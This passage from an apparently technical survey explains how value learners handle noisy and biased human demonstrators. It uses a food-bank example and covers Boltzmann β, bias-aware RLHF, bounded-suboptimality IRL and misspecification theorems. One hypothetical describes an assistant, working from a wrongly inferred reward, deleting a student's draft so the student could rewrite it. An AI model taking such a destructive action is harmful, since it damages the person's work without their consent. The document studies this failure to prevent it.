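In the user study, seven participants each gave five demonstrations and five comparisons for each of five rewards. The researchers made the demonstrations hard by giving people slippery controls. They fitted β on four of the rewards and used it to infer the fifth. This improved inferences from demonstrations and did not worsen inferences from comparisons, which people answered almost perfectly. The gain was especially large when the learner could choose between demonstrations and comparisons. However, a study of seven people steering through a grid is weak evidence about moral choices. Calibration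 may also be harder for moral choices, because few people could convincingly pretend to hold someone else's moral values, even if they could follow a rule like "go by need alone" for an afternoon.

A food bank with several volunteers could fit a β for each of them. Suppose a newcomer, told to go by need, picks a household with a need score of 7 over one with a score of 5 in only 60 of 100 cases. His β is 0.2, while an experienced volunteer's is 1.1. When the learner later decides whether A is better than B by some amount or worse by the same amount, one of the experienced volunteer's choices counts for as much as five or six of the newcomer's. This is reasonable if both are aiming at the right thing, but β measures only how reliably they carried out the calibration task. The most reliable volunteer may still have poor judgement about who ought to get the parcels.

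### A separate β for each judgement

One β per person is still too crude for the volunteer, who is reliable only when nobody is at the desk. Suppose every calibration pairing has needs of 7 and 5. In half of the pairings, both households are strangers waiting outside, and she picks the needier one 90 times out of 100. In the other half, the less needy household is at the desk, and she picks the needier one only 25 times out of 100. Her overall rate is 57.5 per cent, so the best single β is about 0.15, which treats her choices as nearly random. A learner using it would waste most of the information in the choices she makes well.

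In *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026) set β separately for each judgement in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a common way to train language models. In RLHF, people compare pairs of answers, a reward model learns from these comparisons to score answers, and further training pushes the language model towards high-scoring answers. The comparison formula connects the scores to people's choices, normally with one β for everybody.

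In their method, another language model reads the question, the two answers and the person's choice, and estimates the probability D that the choice reflects a cognitive bias. The β for that judgement is

β = 1 / (1 + e^(−k × (θ − D)))

The threshold θ is the value of D at which β falls to one half, and k controls how steeply it falls. In the larger experiment, θ was 0.4 and k was 30, so a choice with a D of 0.3 got a β of 0.95, while one with a D of 0.5 got 0.05. A choice with such a low β hardly changes the reward model's scores.

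D describes the choice rather than the question. In a famous puzzle, people read about Linda, an outspoken philosophy graduate who cares about discrimination. Most think she is more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller, which is impossible because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. Someone who gets this right has resisted the bias, and Horter and colleagues want to keep that judgement. In a small test, they based β only on how likely the question was to provoke a bias. The resulting model gave the right answer 9.4 per cent of the time, no better than with a fixed β. When they based β on the choice instead, the model was right 54.6 per cent of the time.

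The larger experiment used about 29,000 questions on 29 cognitive biases. The researchers paired each right answer with the answer the bias would produce, then simulated annotators who preferred the biased answer three times as often as the right one.

The language model answered correctly 67.6 per cent of the time after training on these labels with a separate β for each, compared with 42.4 per cent without this training. With a fixed β of 0.1, 0.5, 0.9 or 1, it scored only about 2 per cent, and random values of β did no better.

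A fixed β fails here because lowering it for every judgement does not change which answer scores higher. Three out of four labels favour the biased answer, so a model that maximises the score will give that answer almost every time. With separate values, one sound label outweighs three biased ones if its β is more than three times theirs, as it easily is at 0.95 against 0.05.

Accuracy fell as biased labels became more common, but it stayed above the untrained model's 42.4 per cent:

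| Sound labels to biased labels | Right answers with β fixed at 1 | Right answers with β set for each judgement |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 1 | 47.9% | 82.7% |
| 1 to 3 | 1.8% | 67.6% |
| 1 to 5 | 1.8% | 53.5% |

A different base model, Qwen3-8B, improved less, from 45.8 to 60.0 per cent. On a second collection of questions, the method again far outperformed a fixed β, but the test set had only 21 questions and the gain over the untrained model was not statistically significant.

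The results depended heavily on whether the flagging model could recognise the bias. It identified the more biased answer more than 85 per cent of the time for 21 of the biases, and on each of these the trained model gained over 80 percentage points compared with a fixed β. For four others, its accuracy was below 55 per cent, close to guessing, and the gain was at most one point, so the trained model absorbed the bias about as fully as with a fixed β. The researchers also helped the flagging model by using 20 labelled examples of each bias to find the types on which its verdicts were the wrong way round, and reversing those verdicts. They also chose k and θ using questions whose answers they knew.

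All of these questions had known right answers, which ethical choices often lack. Probability theory settles the question about Linda, but no comparable theory determines whether someone who has come to the desk has a claim on the parcel. A model that flagged the volunteer's choices at the desk as biased would be applying somebody's view of that question, and could be criticized as paternalistic. Horter and colleagues reply that they reinterpret choices only where long-established psychological experiments show people choosing less rationally, a defense that applies to the Linda problem but not to the volunteer's choices at the desk.

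Language models that judge answers can also be biased. Xia, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback*, list several known biases, including preferences for longer answers, for whichever answer comes first and for models like themselves. They propose measuring the bias on a smaller set of cases that people have also judged, and subtracting it. Suppose a model flags 300 of 1,000 parcel decisions as biased. In a sample of 100, it flags 30 and a panel of people flags 20. Subtracting the difference of 10 percentage points lowers the estimate for the whole set from 30 per cent to 20. Xia and colleagues apply this idea to the training objective, so that it corrects what the language model learns as well as the overall count. Their correction assumes the human labels are correct, so the food bank would first need a panel whose judgement it trusted.

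### Declaring how far each demonstrator falls short

*Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* drops the noise model altogether. For each demonstrator k, the designer declares a bound εₖ on how far that person's behaviour falls short of the best possible. A reward r remains possible only if every demonstrator satisfies

max over d of (r · d) − r · dₖ ≤ εₖ

Here dₖ records how often demonstrator k takes each action in each situation, with later steps discounted, and r · dₖ is the reward that behaviour earns. The maximum is the most that any behaviour d could earn, so if r is the true reward, the left-hand side is how far the demonstrator falls short of it. Each demonstrator rules out some rewards, and the learner keeps those that remain. A bound of 0.1 has no meaning until the scale of reward is fixed, so the method requires all rewards to be non-negative and to add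 up to one.

In the food-bank example, counting each point of need as one unit fixes the scale. Suppose the learner does not know w, the weight of presence at the desk. In 100 choices between a household with need 7 waiting outside and one with need 5 at the desk, the volunteer gives the parcel to the household at the desk 75 times. If w is zero, she loses two points on each of those 75 choices, an average of 1.5 over all 100, so the food bank declares a bound of 1.5 on her average loss. Every w from 0 to 8 satisfies this bound. At w = 8, the household at the desk counts as a 13, so she loses six points on each of the other 25 choices, which again averages 1.5 over all 100.

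A second volunteer ignores the desk but misreads forms, and gives 80 of 100 parcels to the household at 7. His shortfall is 0.4 if w is zero. Declaring 0.4 as his bound limits w to between 0 and 2.5, and only this narrower range satisfies both his constraint and hers. He also makes many mistakes, but they differ from hers, so his record rules out rewards that hers allows.

The remaining values of w still lead to different decisions. If w is below 2, the parcel should go to the household at 7, and if w is above 2, it should go to the one at the desk. In general, the method can never rule out a reward that scores everything equally, because all behaviour is optimal under it. The method therefore chooses the remaining reward under which the demonstrators' average behaviour outscores a much worse baseline by the widest margin.

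If the baseline is a coin toss, this rule picks w = 0, since the two volunteers together choose the household at 7 in 52.5 per cent of cases. If a third volunteer is as easily swayed by the desk as the first, the average drops to 43 per cent, the coin toss is no longer the worse policy, and the rule picks w = 2.5. The constraints still allow the right answer, but the tie-breaker now selects one that reflects the majority's bias.

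The paper proves two recovery guarantees. Both limit how far the ideal behaviour d* could fall short under any surviving reward, a quantity the paper calls the gap. The first is

gap ≤ min over mixtures of (‖d − d*‖ + ε)

Here d is a weighted mixture of the demonstrators' behaviour, ε is the same mixture of their bounds, and the double bars mean the sum of the differences between d and d*. If some mixture of the demonstrators' behaviour is close to ideal and its bound is small, every surviving reward must give the ideal behaviour a high score.

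The second guarantee does not need anyone to be close to ideal. Take any wrong reward r̃ under which the ideal behaviour would fall more than δ short. The guarantee requires a correct reward r′ and a demonstrator k such that

(r̃ − r′) · (d* − dₖ) > 0, and k's shortfall under r′ is between εₖ − δ and εₖ

The first condition means that switching from the correct reward to the wrong one benefits the ideal behaviour more than it benefits the demonstrator, so the demonstrator's shortfall grows. The second means that this shortfall is already close to the declared bound under the correct reward. Together they imply that the shortfall would exceed the bound under the wrong reward, which rules that reward out. If each such reward is ruled out by at least one demonstrator, the gap is at most δ. The demonstrators can all be poor, provided that their weaknesses differ enough and their shortfalls have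 been declared accurately.

One experiment tested this on a 20-by-20 grid with 20 portals that could shorten the route. In one version, each demonstrator knew about a single portal and otherwise walked as if there were none. Under the reward that the new method inferred, the ideal route fell short by 0.389 with one demonstrator and by 0.043 with 20. With a noise-based method, the shortfall hardly changed, from 0.564 to 0.550. That method pools everyone's behaviour, so the 19 people who walked past a portal outweighed the one who used it. In another version, each new demonstrator knew one more portal than the last, until the twentieth knew them all. The shortfall fell to 0.002 with the new method and 0.330 with the noise-based one.

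The other experiment used a small language model and arithmetic problems that required a chain of up to five tool calls. Each of five simulated demonstrators could use one tool correctly, such as multiplication, and made incorrect calls to the rest. The researchers measured how often the learned scores ranked a correct solution above a nearly correct one. The new method did so 64 per cent of the time with one demonstrator and 75 per cent with all five. The noise-based method averaged 32 per cent, which is worse than chance. The differences are large, but in the grid experiment the noise-based method used a β of 1 for every demonstrator, so the comparison does not show how well it would have done with a fitted β.

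Both guarantees assume that the declared bounds allow the true reward, but a bound that is too tight rules it out. Suppose the food bank thinks well of the first volunteer and declares a bound of 0.3 instead of 1.5. The learner then concludes that w lies between 1.6 and 3.2, and adding the second volunteer's record narrows this to between 1.6 and 2.5. This range excludes the correct value, zero, and the tie-breaker picks 1.6. The agent would then choose a household with need 5 at the desk over one with need 6 outside. The designer gets no warning, because a reward that scores everything equally satisfies all the constraints, so they never contradict one another.

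A loose bound is safer, but it rules out fewer wrong rewards and may not be accurate enough for the second guarantee. When the bounds are unknown, the paper suggests starting with mild ones and tightening them gradually while monitoring performance on validation data. To do this, the food bank would need allocations it already knew to be good or bad.

### Estimating skill that nobody has declared

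In *Imitating the Imperfect*, Pan, Lu and colleagues (2026) try to estimate each demonstrator's skill from the demonstrations themselves, as did earlier methods such as ILEED and VILD. ILEED treats unskilled behaviour as close to random, and VILD assumes that people aim for the ideal action but distort it in their own ways. Pan and colleagues instead assume that all demonstrators mix the same two policies, a good one and a bad one, in different proportions. The bad policy can follow any pattern, not just random noise.

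The method trains a classifier to predict which person produced each recorded action. Suppose the two volunteers contribute equally many actions, and the good policy produced 90 per cent of hers and 10 per cent of his. Her record will then contain 90 per cent of the occurrences of any action that only the good policy produces, and 10 per cent of the occurrences of any action that only the bad policy produces. If her record contains 70 per cent of the occurrences of some action, the probability that it came from the good policy is (0.7 − 0.1) / (0.9 − 0.1), or 0.75. The proportions are unknown at first, so the method starts with random estimates, scores the actions, re-estimates each person's skill from the scores, and repeats. The agent then trains with the scores as rewards.

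Swapping the two skill levels fits the records just as well. He becomes the expert, and the same action scores 0.25. This is the same ambiguity between a reward and its opposite. Pan and colleagues resolve it by asking an expert to check a few of the labels. They used five queries in the main tests and found that one worked about as well. One normative judgement was enough only because the method had already sorted the actions into two groups.

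The experiments tested the method on four simulated robots, each with six demonstrators who supplied 5,000 recorded steps. When the demonstrators' share of good steps ranged from 10 to 90 per cent, the skill estimates were almost exact. On a four-legged robot, the method scored 6,085, compared with 1,744 for the best rival method that used the same mixed data. When the share ranged from only 5 to 15 per cent, the method overestimated skill, rating the four-legged robot's worst demonstrator at about 15 per cent instead of 5. Further refinement while the robot practised corrected most of the wrong labels and brought the final score to 5,932.

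These conditions favoured the method because the researchers had built each record by mixing steps from a well-trained controller and a poorly trained one, exactly as the method assumes. They also set the assumed proportion of good steps to the true average. When they set it to 20 per cent instead of the correct 10, the four-legged robot's score fell from 5,932 to 1,757.

Human demonstrators are unlikely to share a single bad policy. One volunteer might favour her friends, another might misread forms, and a third might be good with families but careless with pensioners. A flaw they all share is harder still to detect. If every volunteer favours people at the desk to the same degree, that habit is as common in the best records as in the worst, so the classifier cannot identify it as a flaw.

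## Modelling known biases, and the cost of a wrong model

A learner that compares volunteers cannot detect a bias they all share, but a designer who knows about the bias can build it into the planner. For each candidate reward, the learner then predicts what someone with that reward and that bias would do, and checks the prediction against the record. For example, if the designer models the pull of the desk as a three-point distraction, need alone explains the volunteer's choices between strangers, and the learner infers that she does not value presence.

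Modelling a known bias works only if the designer has picked the right bias and roughly the right strength. Researchers disagree about how much harm a mistake does.

### An impatient volunteer

Impatience is harder to write down than a fixed distraction, because its effect changes as a person gets closer to something she wants. Evans and colleagues use the general form of hyperbolic discounting,

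value = reward / (1 + k × delay)

where k sets how steeply the person discounts.

Suppose the volunteer has time for one job before lunch. She could visit a needy household thirty minutes up the road, which is worth 10 to her, or stop after twenty minutes to return some crates to a shop, which is worth 6. We count the delay in ten-minute steps and set k to 1.

| When she compares them | Errand at the shop | Needy household |
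|---|---|---|
| Before setting out | 6/3 = 2 | 10/4 = 2.5 |
| After ten minutes | 6/2 = 3 | 10/3 = 3.3 |
| On reaching the shop | 6/1 = 6 | 10/2 = 5 |

She sets out for the household and stops at the shop.

If she is also Boltzmann-rational with a β of 1, she stops at the shop on 73 mornings out of 100, because the errand leads by one unit when she is there. A learner that allows only for noise concludes that she values the errand one unit more than the household, when she values the household four units more.

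Suppose she also writes down her plan each morning before she leaves. The household is then ahead by half a unit, so she plans to visit it on 62 mornings out of 100. A noise-only learner can't make sense of the two records together. It counts 89 choices for the household and 111 for the errand, and concludes that she slightly prefers the errand. A learner that knows how she discounts can write an equation for each record:

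at the shop: errand − household/2 = 1

before setting out: errand/3 − household/4 = −0.5

The only solution is 6 for the errand and 10 for the household.

That answer rests on a normative assumption. By putting the discount in the demonstrator's planner, the designer treats it as an error. Someone who thought help really is better when it comes sooner would put at least part of the discount in the demonstrator's reward.

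### Foreseeing temptation

The volunteer's plan failed because she did not foresee that she would change her mind. Evans and colleagues call such a planner naive. When a naive planner imagines reaching the shop, she measures delays from the moment of planning, so she expects to prefer the household. A sophisticated planner measures them from the moment of the choice and correctly predicts that she will stop.

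A sophisticated volunteer can act on that prediction. Suppose a back road avoids the shop and reaches the household in 35 minutes. When she sets out, reaching the household that way is worth 10/4.5, or 2.2, while the main road will get her only the errand, worth 2, so she takes the back road. If the back road took 45 minutes, the household would be worth only 1.8, and she would deliberately head for the shop. A noise-only learner would attribute her choice of the back road to a random error or a preference for back roads.

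Evans and colleagues modelled the same situation on a grid of streets with a vegetarian café and two branches of a doughnut shop. Alice, who is naive, walks towards the café but turns into a doughnut shop on the way. Beth, who is sophisticated, takes a longer route to the café. The learner observes only the path and has to jointly infer the person's values, beliefs, discount rate, noise level and type of planning. It calculates how probable the observed path is under every combination in a grid of possible settings.

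A single path can narrow the values considerably. If the errand is worth 6, a naive volunteer who never slips will plan to visit the household but then stop at the shop only if the household is worth between 8 and 12. Below 8 she would have planned on the errand, and above 12 she would have walked past the shop. The learner that observed Alice likewise inferred that, unless her choices were very noisy, she valued the café more than the doughnuts, but not by much.

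False beliefs make the same path ambiguous again. Beth's longer route also passes a noodle shop, which is closed. If she thought it was open, she may have wanted noodles and settled for the café. If she knew it was closed, the learner can't infer from her route how much she likes noodles. To work out what she values, the learner must also consider what she believed.

### Checking the model against human judges

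An imaginary diner has no true preferences to check a model against, so Evans and colleagues compared their model's inferences with people's judgments. In one experiment, 120 participants were told that the diner was well informed and saw two earlier trips that suggested a preference for the café. They gave their highest ratings to explanations in which Alice gave in to temptation and Beth avoided it.

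Another 71 participants wrote their own explanations without that background. The model's three most plausible kinds of explanation for each path matched the participants', but both rankings put false beliefs and plain preferences above temptation. Temptation fits only a narrow range of values, such as 8 to 12 above, so it is a less likely explanation when the learner knows nothing else about the person.

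The last experiment is the most relevant to learning values. Fifty participants saw a diner choose doughnuts on two trips and take the long route to the café on a third. A model without time inconsistency inferred that the diner preferred doughnuts. Evans and colleagues' model gave a probability of 0.59 that the diner preferred the café, and 54 per cent of participants thought so too. The margin of error was seven points either way, so opinion may have been evenly split. This is reasonable evidence that people don't infer preferences just by counting visits, but much weaker evidence that they take temptation into account. Human judges can also share the biases they are judging, and Evans and colleagues say that finding a better standard is a priority.

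### Biases as changes to one equation

Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, derived a whole family of biases from the Bellman equation, the standard recipe for planning several steps ahead. It defines the value V of a situation s as

V(s) = max over a of Σ P(s′ | s, a) × (r(s, a, s′) + γ × V(s′))

Here P is the probability that action a leads to situation s′, r is the immediate reward, and γ is a number below 1 that discounts later rewards. A rational planner repeats the calculation until the values settle, then takes the best action.

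Each bias changes one part of the equation. Random slips replace the maximum with the Boltzmann rule. The illusion of control, a tendency to overestimate one's influence over chance events, changes P by raising every probability to a power n and rescaling the results to add up to one. If n is 2, a volunteer with an 80 per cent chance of finding a family at home acts as if the chance were 94 per cent. Optimism also changes P, by inflating the probability of good outcomes. A bias from prospect theory, a psychological account of how people weigh gains and losses, changes r by shrinking large amounts and weighting losses separately. Someone who remembers only the best moment of an experience replaces the sum of present and future reward with whichever is larger. Short-sighted people have too low a γ or stop calculating after a few steps.

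Chan and colleagues simulated their demonstrators because they had to know the true rewards to score the learner. They generated 20 small random environments, each with ten situations, two actions and 64 possible rewards. They gave the learner the type and exact strength of the demonstrator's bias, and it calculated the probability of each reward from up to 30 of the demonstrator's steps. They scored it by log loss, which is lower when the learner assigns the true reward a higher probability.

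Many biases made inference worse, especially at extreme strengths. But every bias except the one from prospect theory had at least one strength at which the learner did better than with a perfectly rational demonstrator. Strong optimism helped the most.

The errand shows how a bias can help us infer what someone values. A patient volunteer who never slips visits the household whenever the visit is worth more than 6, so we can't tell from her record whether it is worth 7 or 70. The impatient volunteer plans to visit only if it is worth more than 8, and walks past the shop only if it is worth more than 12. From her plans and actions together, we can tell whether the value is below 8, between 8 and 12, or above 12. Random slips can help in the same way. A perfectly rational person always takes the better of two options, however small the difference, but a Boltzmann-rational person takes it more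 often when the difference is larger, so we can infer the size of the difference from how often she picks each one.

Chan and colleagues found a similar effect in a driving simulation with four possible rewards. A driver who looked seven steps ahead behaved much the same under all four, so the learner gained almost no information about which reward the driver had (0.004, where 1.386 would identify it with certainty). A driver who looked only three steps ahead went off the road to overtake when speed mattered enough, and merged normally when it did not. From this driver the learner gained 0.696, about enough to halve the number of candidate rewards.

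These gains require a precise model of the bias, and the demonstrators were programs rather than people. Chan and colleagues suggest that people could learn to act short-sightedly when demonstrating a task, to make their demonstrations more informative. This approach suits a driving simulator better than a food bank, where a deliberately short-sighted demonstration could leave someone without a food parcel.

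### When the learner has the wrong bias

The same study measured what happens when the learner treats every biased demonstrator as merely noisy. The damage was much greater than any difference between one bias and another. Learning from the demonstrations could even leave the learner worse off than keeping its initial probabilities. For example, a learner that spreads its belief evenly over 64 possible rewards has a log loss of 4.2, while one that misreads the demonstrations and gives the true reward a probability of one in a thousand has a worse log loss of 6.9.

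A roughly correct model avoided much of this damage. A learner that assumed the right kind of bias but the wrong strength still did better in many cases than one that treated the demonstrator's errors as noise. The same was true of a learner that confused two kinds of short-sightedness, a low discount factor γ and a limit on the number of steps planned ahead.

The volunteer's two records show why an approximate model can be enough. A learner that assumes a k of 0.5, half the true figure, infers that the errand is worth 11 and the household 15. With a k of 2, it infers about 4.1 and 9.2. Both pairs of values are wrong, but both rank the household first. Only the learner that ignores discounting ranks the errand first.

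Modelling the wrong bias can be worse than using a crude model. In an example from *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, a student starts a paper a month before the deadline, expecting it to take two weeks, but misses the deadline because of the planning fallacy, a common tendency to underestimate how long work will take. A learner that instead explains the behaviour by hyperbolic discounting might infer that the student enjoys long nights of writing. An assistant trying to help could then delete the draft so that the student could enjoy writing it again.

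A learner's model can also be wrong about which options the person considered. Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2020), in *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*, describe a shopper who buys an expensive packet of peanuts because its flashy wrapping makes it the only one she notices. If the learner's model includes the cheaper, larger packet among the options she saw, it will infer that she likes flashy wrapping, high prices and fewer peanuts. Similarly, a volunteer who reads only the top ten forms in a pile of forty may give a parcel to a household with a need score of 6 because it is the neediest of the ten. A learner built on the assumption that she read all forty, including one with a score of 9, will infer that she passed over the neediest household on purpose.

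Freedman and colleagues found in simulations that the typical mistake of this kind left the agent's behaviour unchanged. They also proved that if the person would make the same choice from either set of options, and the learner is as likely to add options as to leave them out, the effects cancel on average. The serious failures came when the person had never considered the best option. In one test, a simulated person considered only paths that ended at the goal, and so had to cross lava. The learner assumed that the person had rejected a path that avoided the lava, and inferred a badly wrong reward.

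### Learning the bias from data

A designer who doesn't know the bias could try to learn it. Shah and colleagues did this with a neural network that imitated the demonstrator's planner, but they had to make two assumptions to get around the impossibility theorem. The first is that the demonstrator plans in the same way across similar tasks. This alone does not separate a reward from its opposite, so they also assumed either that the learner knows the true reward for some tasks or that the demonstrator is close to optimal.

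In the first version, as in the food bank's training exercise, the researchers train the network on tasks with known rewards until it can predict the demonstrator's behaviour. They then freeze the network and adjust the reward for each new task until the network's predictions match what the demonstrator did there. In the second version, they first train the network to imitate a simulated optimal planner, then adjust both the network and the rewards to fit the demonstrations.

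Shah and colleagues tested both versions on random grids with 12 simulated demonstrators. One was optimal, five had a bias such as impatience or overconfidence, and six were noisy versions of these. They measured how much of the maximum reward an agent could earn by planning well with the inferred reward.

| What the network's planner was based on | Share of maximum reward, averaged over all 12 |
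|---|---|
| An optimal demonstrator | 67.0% |
| A Boltzmann-rational demonstrator | 79.7% |
| The actual demonstrator, with known rewards for some tasks | 89.5% |
| The actual demonstrator, starting from an optimal planner | about 86% |

Learning the bias therefore gained about ten percentage points over the better fixed assumption. When the researchers removed the optimal starting point from the last method and supplied no known rewards, the average fell to about zero. The network could still predict behaviour, but it had no information to determine the sign of the reward.

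The neural network also reduced performance, because it only approximates planning. For the optimal demonstrator, inference with an exact planner earned 98.1 per cent of the maximum, compared with 86.9 per cent for the network that had learned from known rewards. Shah and colleagues wrote that this loss "dwarfed" the benefit of learning the bias. In their figures, the two look about equal, and the comparison is uneven because the loss is for one demonstrator and the gain is an average over twelve.

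Their full results are more favourable to learning the bias. Although the exact planner, built for an optimal demonstrator, also beat the network on all five steady but biased demonstrators, it earned less than 9 per cent of the maximum on two of the noisy ones and averaged only 71.9 per cent over all twelve. A designer who expects steady, nearly rational behaviour can reasonably prefer the exact planner. Most food-bank volunteers don't behave that way, but most food banks could not supply the 7,000 demonstrations with known rewards used to train the network.

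### How wrong a model can be

Every model of a person is wrong to some degree, so designers need to know whether a small error in the model causes only a small error in the inferred reward. *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) proves that a small model error can cause a large reward error, but that under certain assumptions the reward error stays small.

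They measure the error in the model by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which averages the logarithm of the ratio between the true probability of each action and the predicted one. If the volunteer picks the household at the desk 75 per cent of the time and the model predicts 50 per cent, the divergence is

0.75 × ln(0.75/0.5) + 0.25 × ln(0.25/0.5), or about 0.13.

It is zero when the predictions are exactly right.

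The unfavourable result applies to tasks with a continuous range of actions, such as steering. For any model and any set of demonstrations, Hong and colleagues can construct a person who differs from the model by as little as they like, but whose true reward is very far from the inferred one. This person differs from the model only at the actions in the data. For example, the person might overvalue one precise steering angle, the one demonstrated. Hong and colleagues think such a person is unlikely to exist.

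Their favourable result is an upper bound on the expected error:

expected squared error in the reward ≤ (2/c) × average divergence

The bound requires strong log-concavity, which roughly means that as the learner tries different rewards, the fit to any observed action rises to a single peak and then falls. The constant c measures how sharply it falls. If c is 0.5 and the divergence is 0.1, the expected squared error is at most 0.4, and halving the divergence halves the bound. Someone who prefers chocolate to vanilla meets the condition if making chocolate more rewarding never makes her switch to vanilla. Hong and colleagues give a simple navigation problem that violates the condition, because going up is best when the unknown reward is low or high but not when it is in between.

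A linear bound can still be too loose to be useful. Hong and colleagues also derive a bound on the divergence that a wrong γ can cause. In a grid like theirs, with five actions and a largest reward of 3, using a γ of 0.97 instead of 0.98 allows a divergence of up to 500 under this bound. Their unknown reward lay between 1 and 4, so its squared error could never exceed 9. The linear bound would improve on that limit only if c were greater than about 111.

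The experiments were more encouraging than this arithmetic. Hong and colleagues simulated people who underestimated the risk of slipping, discounted future rewards too heavily or were still learning the task. The error in the inferred reward grew steadily with the error in the learner's model of the person. They also asked ten people to play Lunar Lander, in which the player steers a spacecraft onto a landing pad. The players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways. The learner had to infer the pad's position from their play, and its estimate improved as the researchers shifted its model from a near-optimal player towards a copy of the human players. In all of these tests, however, the learner had to infer only one number, and a moral reward function has many.

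Skalse and Abate (2023), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, asked when a learner with unlimited data can infer a reward that is exactly right for its intended use. If the aim is to find the best policies, a learner using the Boltzmann model can succeed under any pattern of noise, provided that the person takes the best action most often in every situation. The volunteer's misreadings meet this condition, but the pull of the desk does not, because it leads her to pick the less needy household 75 times out of 100. If the learner also has to rank all other policies correctly, the only error the model can contain is a wrong value of β. Ghosal and colleagues showed that a wrong β can still do a lot of harm when the learner has only a few choices to learn from.

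A model that assumes perfectly optimal behaviour is not robust to any error. None of the standard models is robust to a wrong discount factor γ or wrong assumptions about where actions lead, although Skalse and Abate expected that small errors in these would still give a similar reward.

Skalse and Abate's next paper, *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024), showed that this was too hopeful. It measured the distance between two rewards on a scale from 0 to 1, where 0 means they rank every policy identically and 0.5 means they are nearly unrelated. If the learner is even slightly wrong about the discount factor γ or about where actions lead, no standard model can guarantee an error below 0.5.

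Such a tiny mistake matters because some parts of a reward cancel out at only one value of γ. Suppose the volunteer's true reward includes 900 extra points for entering a certain street and a loss of 1,000 for leaving it one step later. Her γ is 0.9, so when she enters, the later loss counts as 900 and cancels the bonus, and only need affects whether she goes there. A learner that assumes a γ of 0.91 counts the loss as 910, so it infers an entry bonus of 910 to explain why she still visits whenever need requires it. An agent that pursues this inferred reward with her γ of 0.9 gets ten spurious points for each visit, enough to outweigh almost any difference in need. If the agent uses 0.91 instead, it ignores the net loss of ten points that each visit brings under her true reward at that γ. Even if the assumed γ were closer to hers, larger bonuses and losses would produce the same ten-point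 error.

### Average cases and worst cases

Both sets of theorems are correct, but they answer different questions. Skalse and Abate ask whether a learner is safe whatever the true reward is. Hong and colleagues ask how far off the learner will be on average, for one true reward that the data can identify and that meets their condition. Skalse and Abate therefore have to allow for a volunteer whose reward includes 900 points for entering a street and a loss of 1,000 for leaving it, but a designer who allows only weights on need, friendship and presence at the desk has already excluded her.

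The two papers also measure errors differently. Hong and colleagues compare the numerical values of the rewards. By that measure, a reward of 0.01 per unit of need is very close to a reward of -0.01, even though they lead to opposite allocations. Rewards of 1 and 100 per unit are far apart but lead to the same allocation. Skalse and Abate compare how the rewards rank policies, which matters more to the people who receive the parcels. They also object that more than one reward usually fits the data equally well, and that nobody has shown when log-concavity holds. Hong and colleagues accept part of this criticism, warning that anyone who relies on their bound when the condition fails could unknowingly make a catastrophic inference.

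The tests by Chan and colleagues give some reason for hope, since they also used small sets of possible rewards and a roughly correct model of the bias was often good enough. A designer should therefore narrow the set of rewards first, then identify the kind of bias, and then refine the estimate of its strength. Skalse and Abate agree that restricting the rewards may avoid some of their negative results, but point out that the restricted set must contain the true reward. A food bank that left illness out of its set of possible rewards could model a volunteer's distraction perfectly and still misinterpret every parcel she gave to a sick child. Skalse and Abate also leave open whether hyperbolic discounting is as fragile as ordinary discounting.

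### Shortcuts in moral choices

Most of these biases concern delay and risk. When people choose between two recipients, their errors are more likely to come from how they use the available facts. A cognitively faithful model predicts a person's choice and also represents the steps that led to it, including any shortcuts.

Suppose another volunteer treats all need scores of 7 or more as equally urgent. He picks a household with need 7 over one with need 6 in 95 cases out of 100, but is evenly split between households with needs of 9 and 7. A model that gives each point of need a fixed weight, fitted to 100 choices of each kind, predicts that he will pick the needier household 59 times in the first comparison and 68 times in the second. Both predictions are wrong, and the second is higher even though he is only guessing in that comparison. A model with a threshold at 7 fits both sets of choices.

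He may use the threshold to save effort, or because he believes that everyone in urgent need has an equal claim. A faithful model cannot show which explanation is right, but it gives the food bank a definite rule to accept or reject, which a weighted sum would have obscured by averaging.

People's shortcuts can also change, as they did for some participants in Keswani and colleagues' kidney study. A model with fixed weights has to treat that change as noise, while a model of the steps could represent it as a move to a simpler rule. Horter and colleagues' method flags biased judgements without modelling the steps. This is enough to discount a bad label, but it doesn't recover the value behind the label, which the equations for the errand did.

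Each bias calls for its own kind of evidence, and a longer record of the same choices is rarely the right kind.

| Bias | How to model it | Data the learner needs |
|---|---|---|
| Random slips | Boltzmann choice with a fitted β | Choices on a task with a known reward |
| Impatience | Divide each reward by 1 + k × delay | The same choice made in advance and on the spot |
| Impatience that the person foresees | Count delays from the moment of each future choice | Detours and other steps to avoid temptation |
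| False belief | Plan with the person's probabilities instead of the true ones | A record of what the person had seen or heard |
| Illusion of control or optimism | Distort the probabilities of outcomes | Choices with known odds and known rewards |
| Exaggerated fear of losses | Weight losses separately from gains | Choices between known gains and losses |
| Unnoticed options | Limit the choice to the options the person considered | A record of which forms or products the person looked at |
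| Shortcuts with facts | Thresholds or ignored features | Pairs on either side of a suspected threshold |
| Unknown but stable bias | A neural network in place of the planner | Thousands of demonstrations on similar tasks, with some known rewards or a nearly optimal demonstrator |

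## Separating ethics from self-interest in a demonstrator's choices

None of these models would remove the volunteer's favouritism towards her friends, because it is a goal she pursues competently, not an error in her planning.

*Value Alignment or Misalignment* (Arnold, Kasenberg and Scheutz, 2017) describes a simulated shopper who is competent at doing wrong. A trinket is worth $60 to the shopper and costs $30, so buying it brings a gain of 30. Stealing it brings 60, minus a penalty of 100 if the shopper is caught. On average, stealing pays better if the chance of being caught is below 30 per cent. A learner that watched this shopper would conclude that shoplifting is worthwhile, which is correct by the shopper's own values.

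People mix generosity with self-interest in less dramatic ways. Oliveira, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Culturally-Attuned Moral Machines*, had 300 Americans play a cooking game in which each soup took three onions and earned its cook ten points. Participants had onions close to their stove, while a computer-controlled cook next door had to walk much further. They could leave an onion on a shared counter for the other cook, but doing so took time. In the first round, the 110 Latino participants shared about one onion for every four soups they delivered, and the 190 White participants about one for every seven. The researchers used IRL to infer a reward function for each group. Both functions assigned a high value to onions in the cook's own pot, but the Latino group's assigned a higher value to an onion left on the counter than the White group's did.

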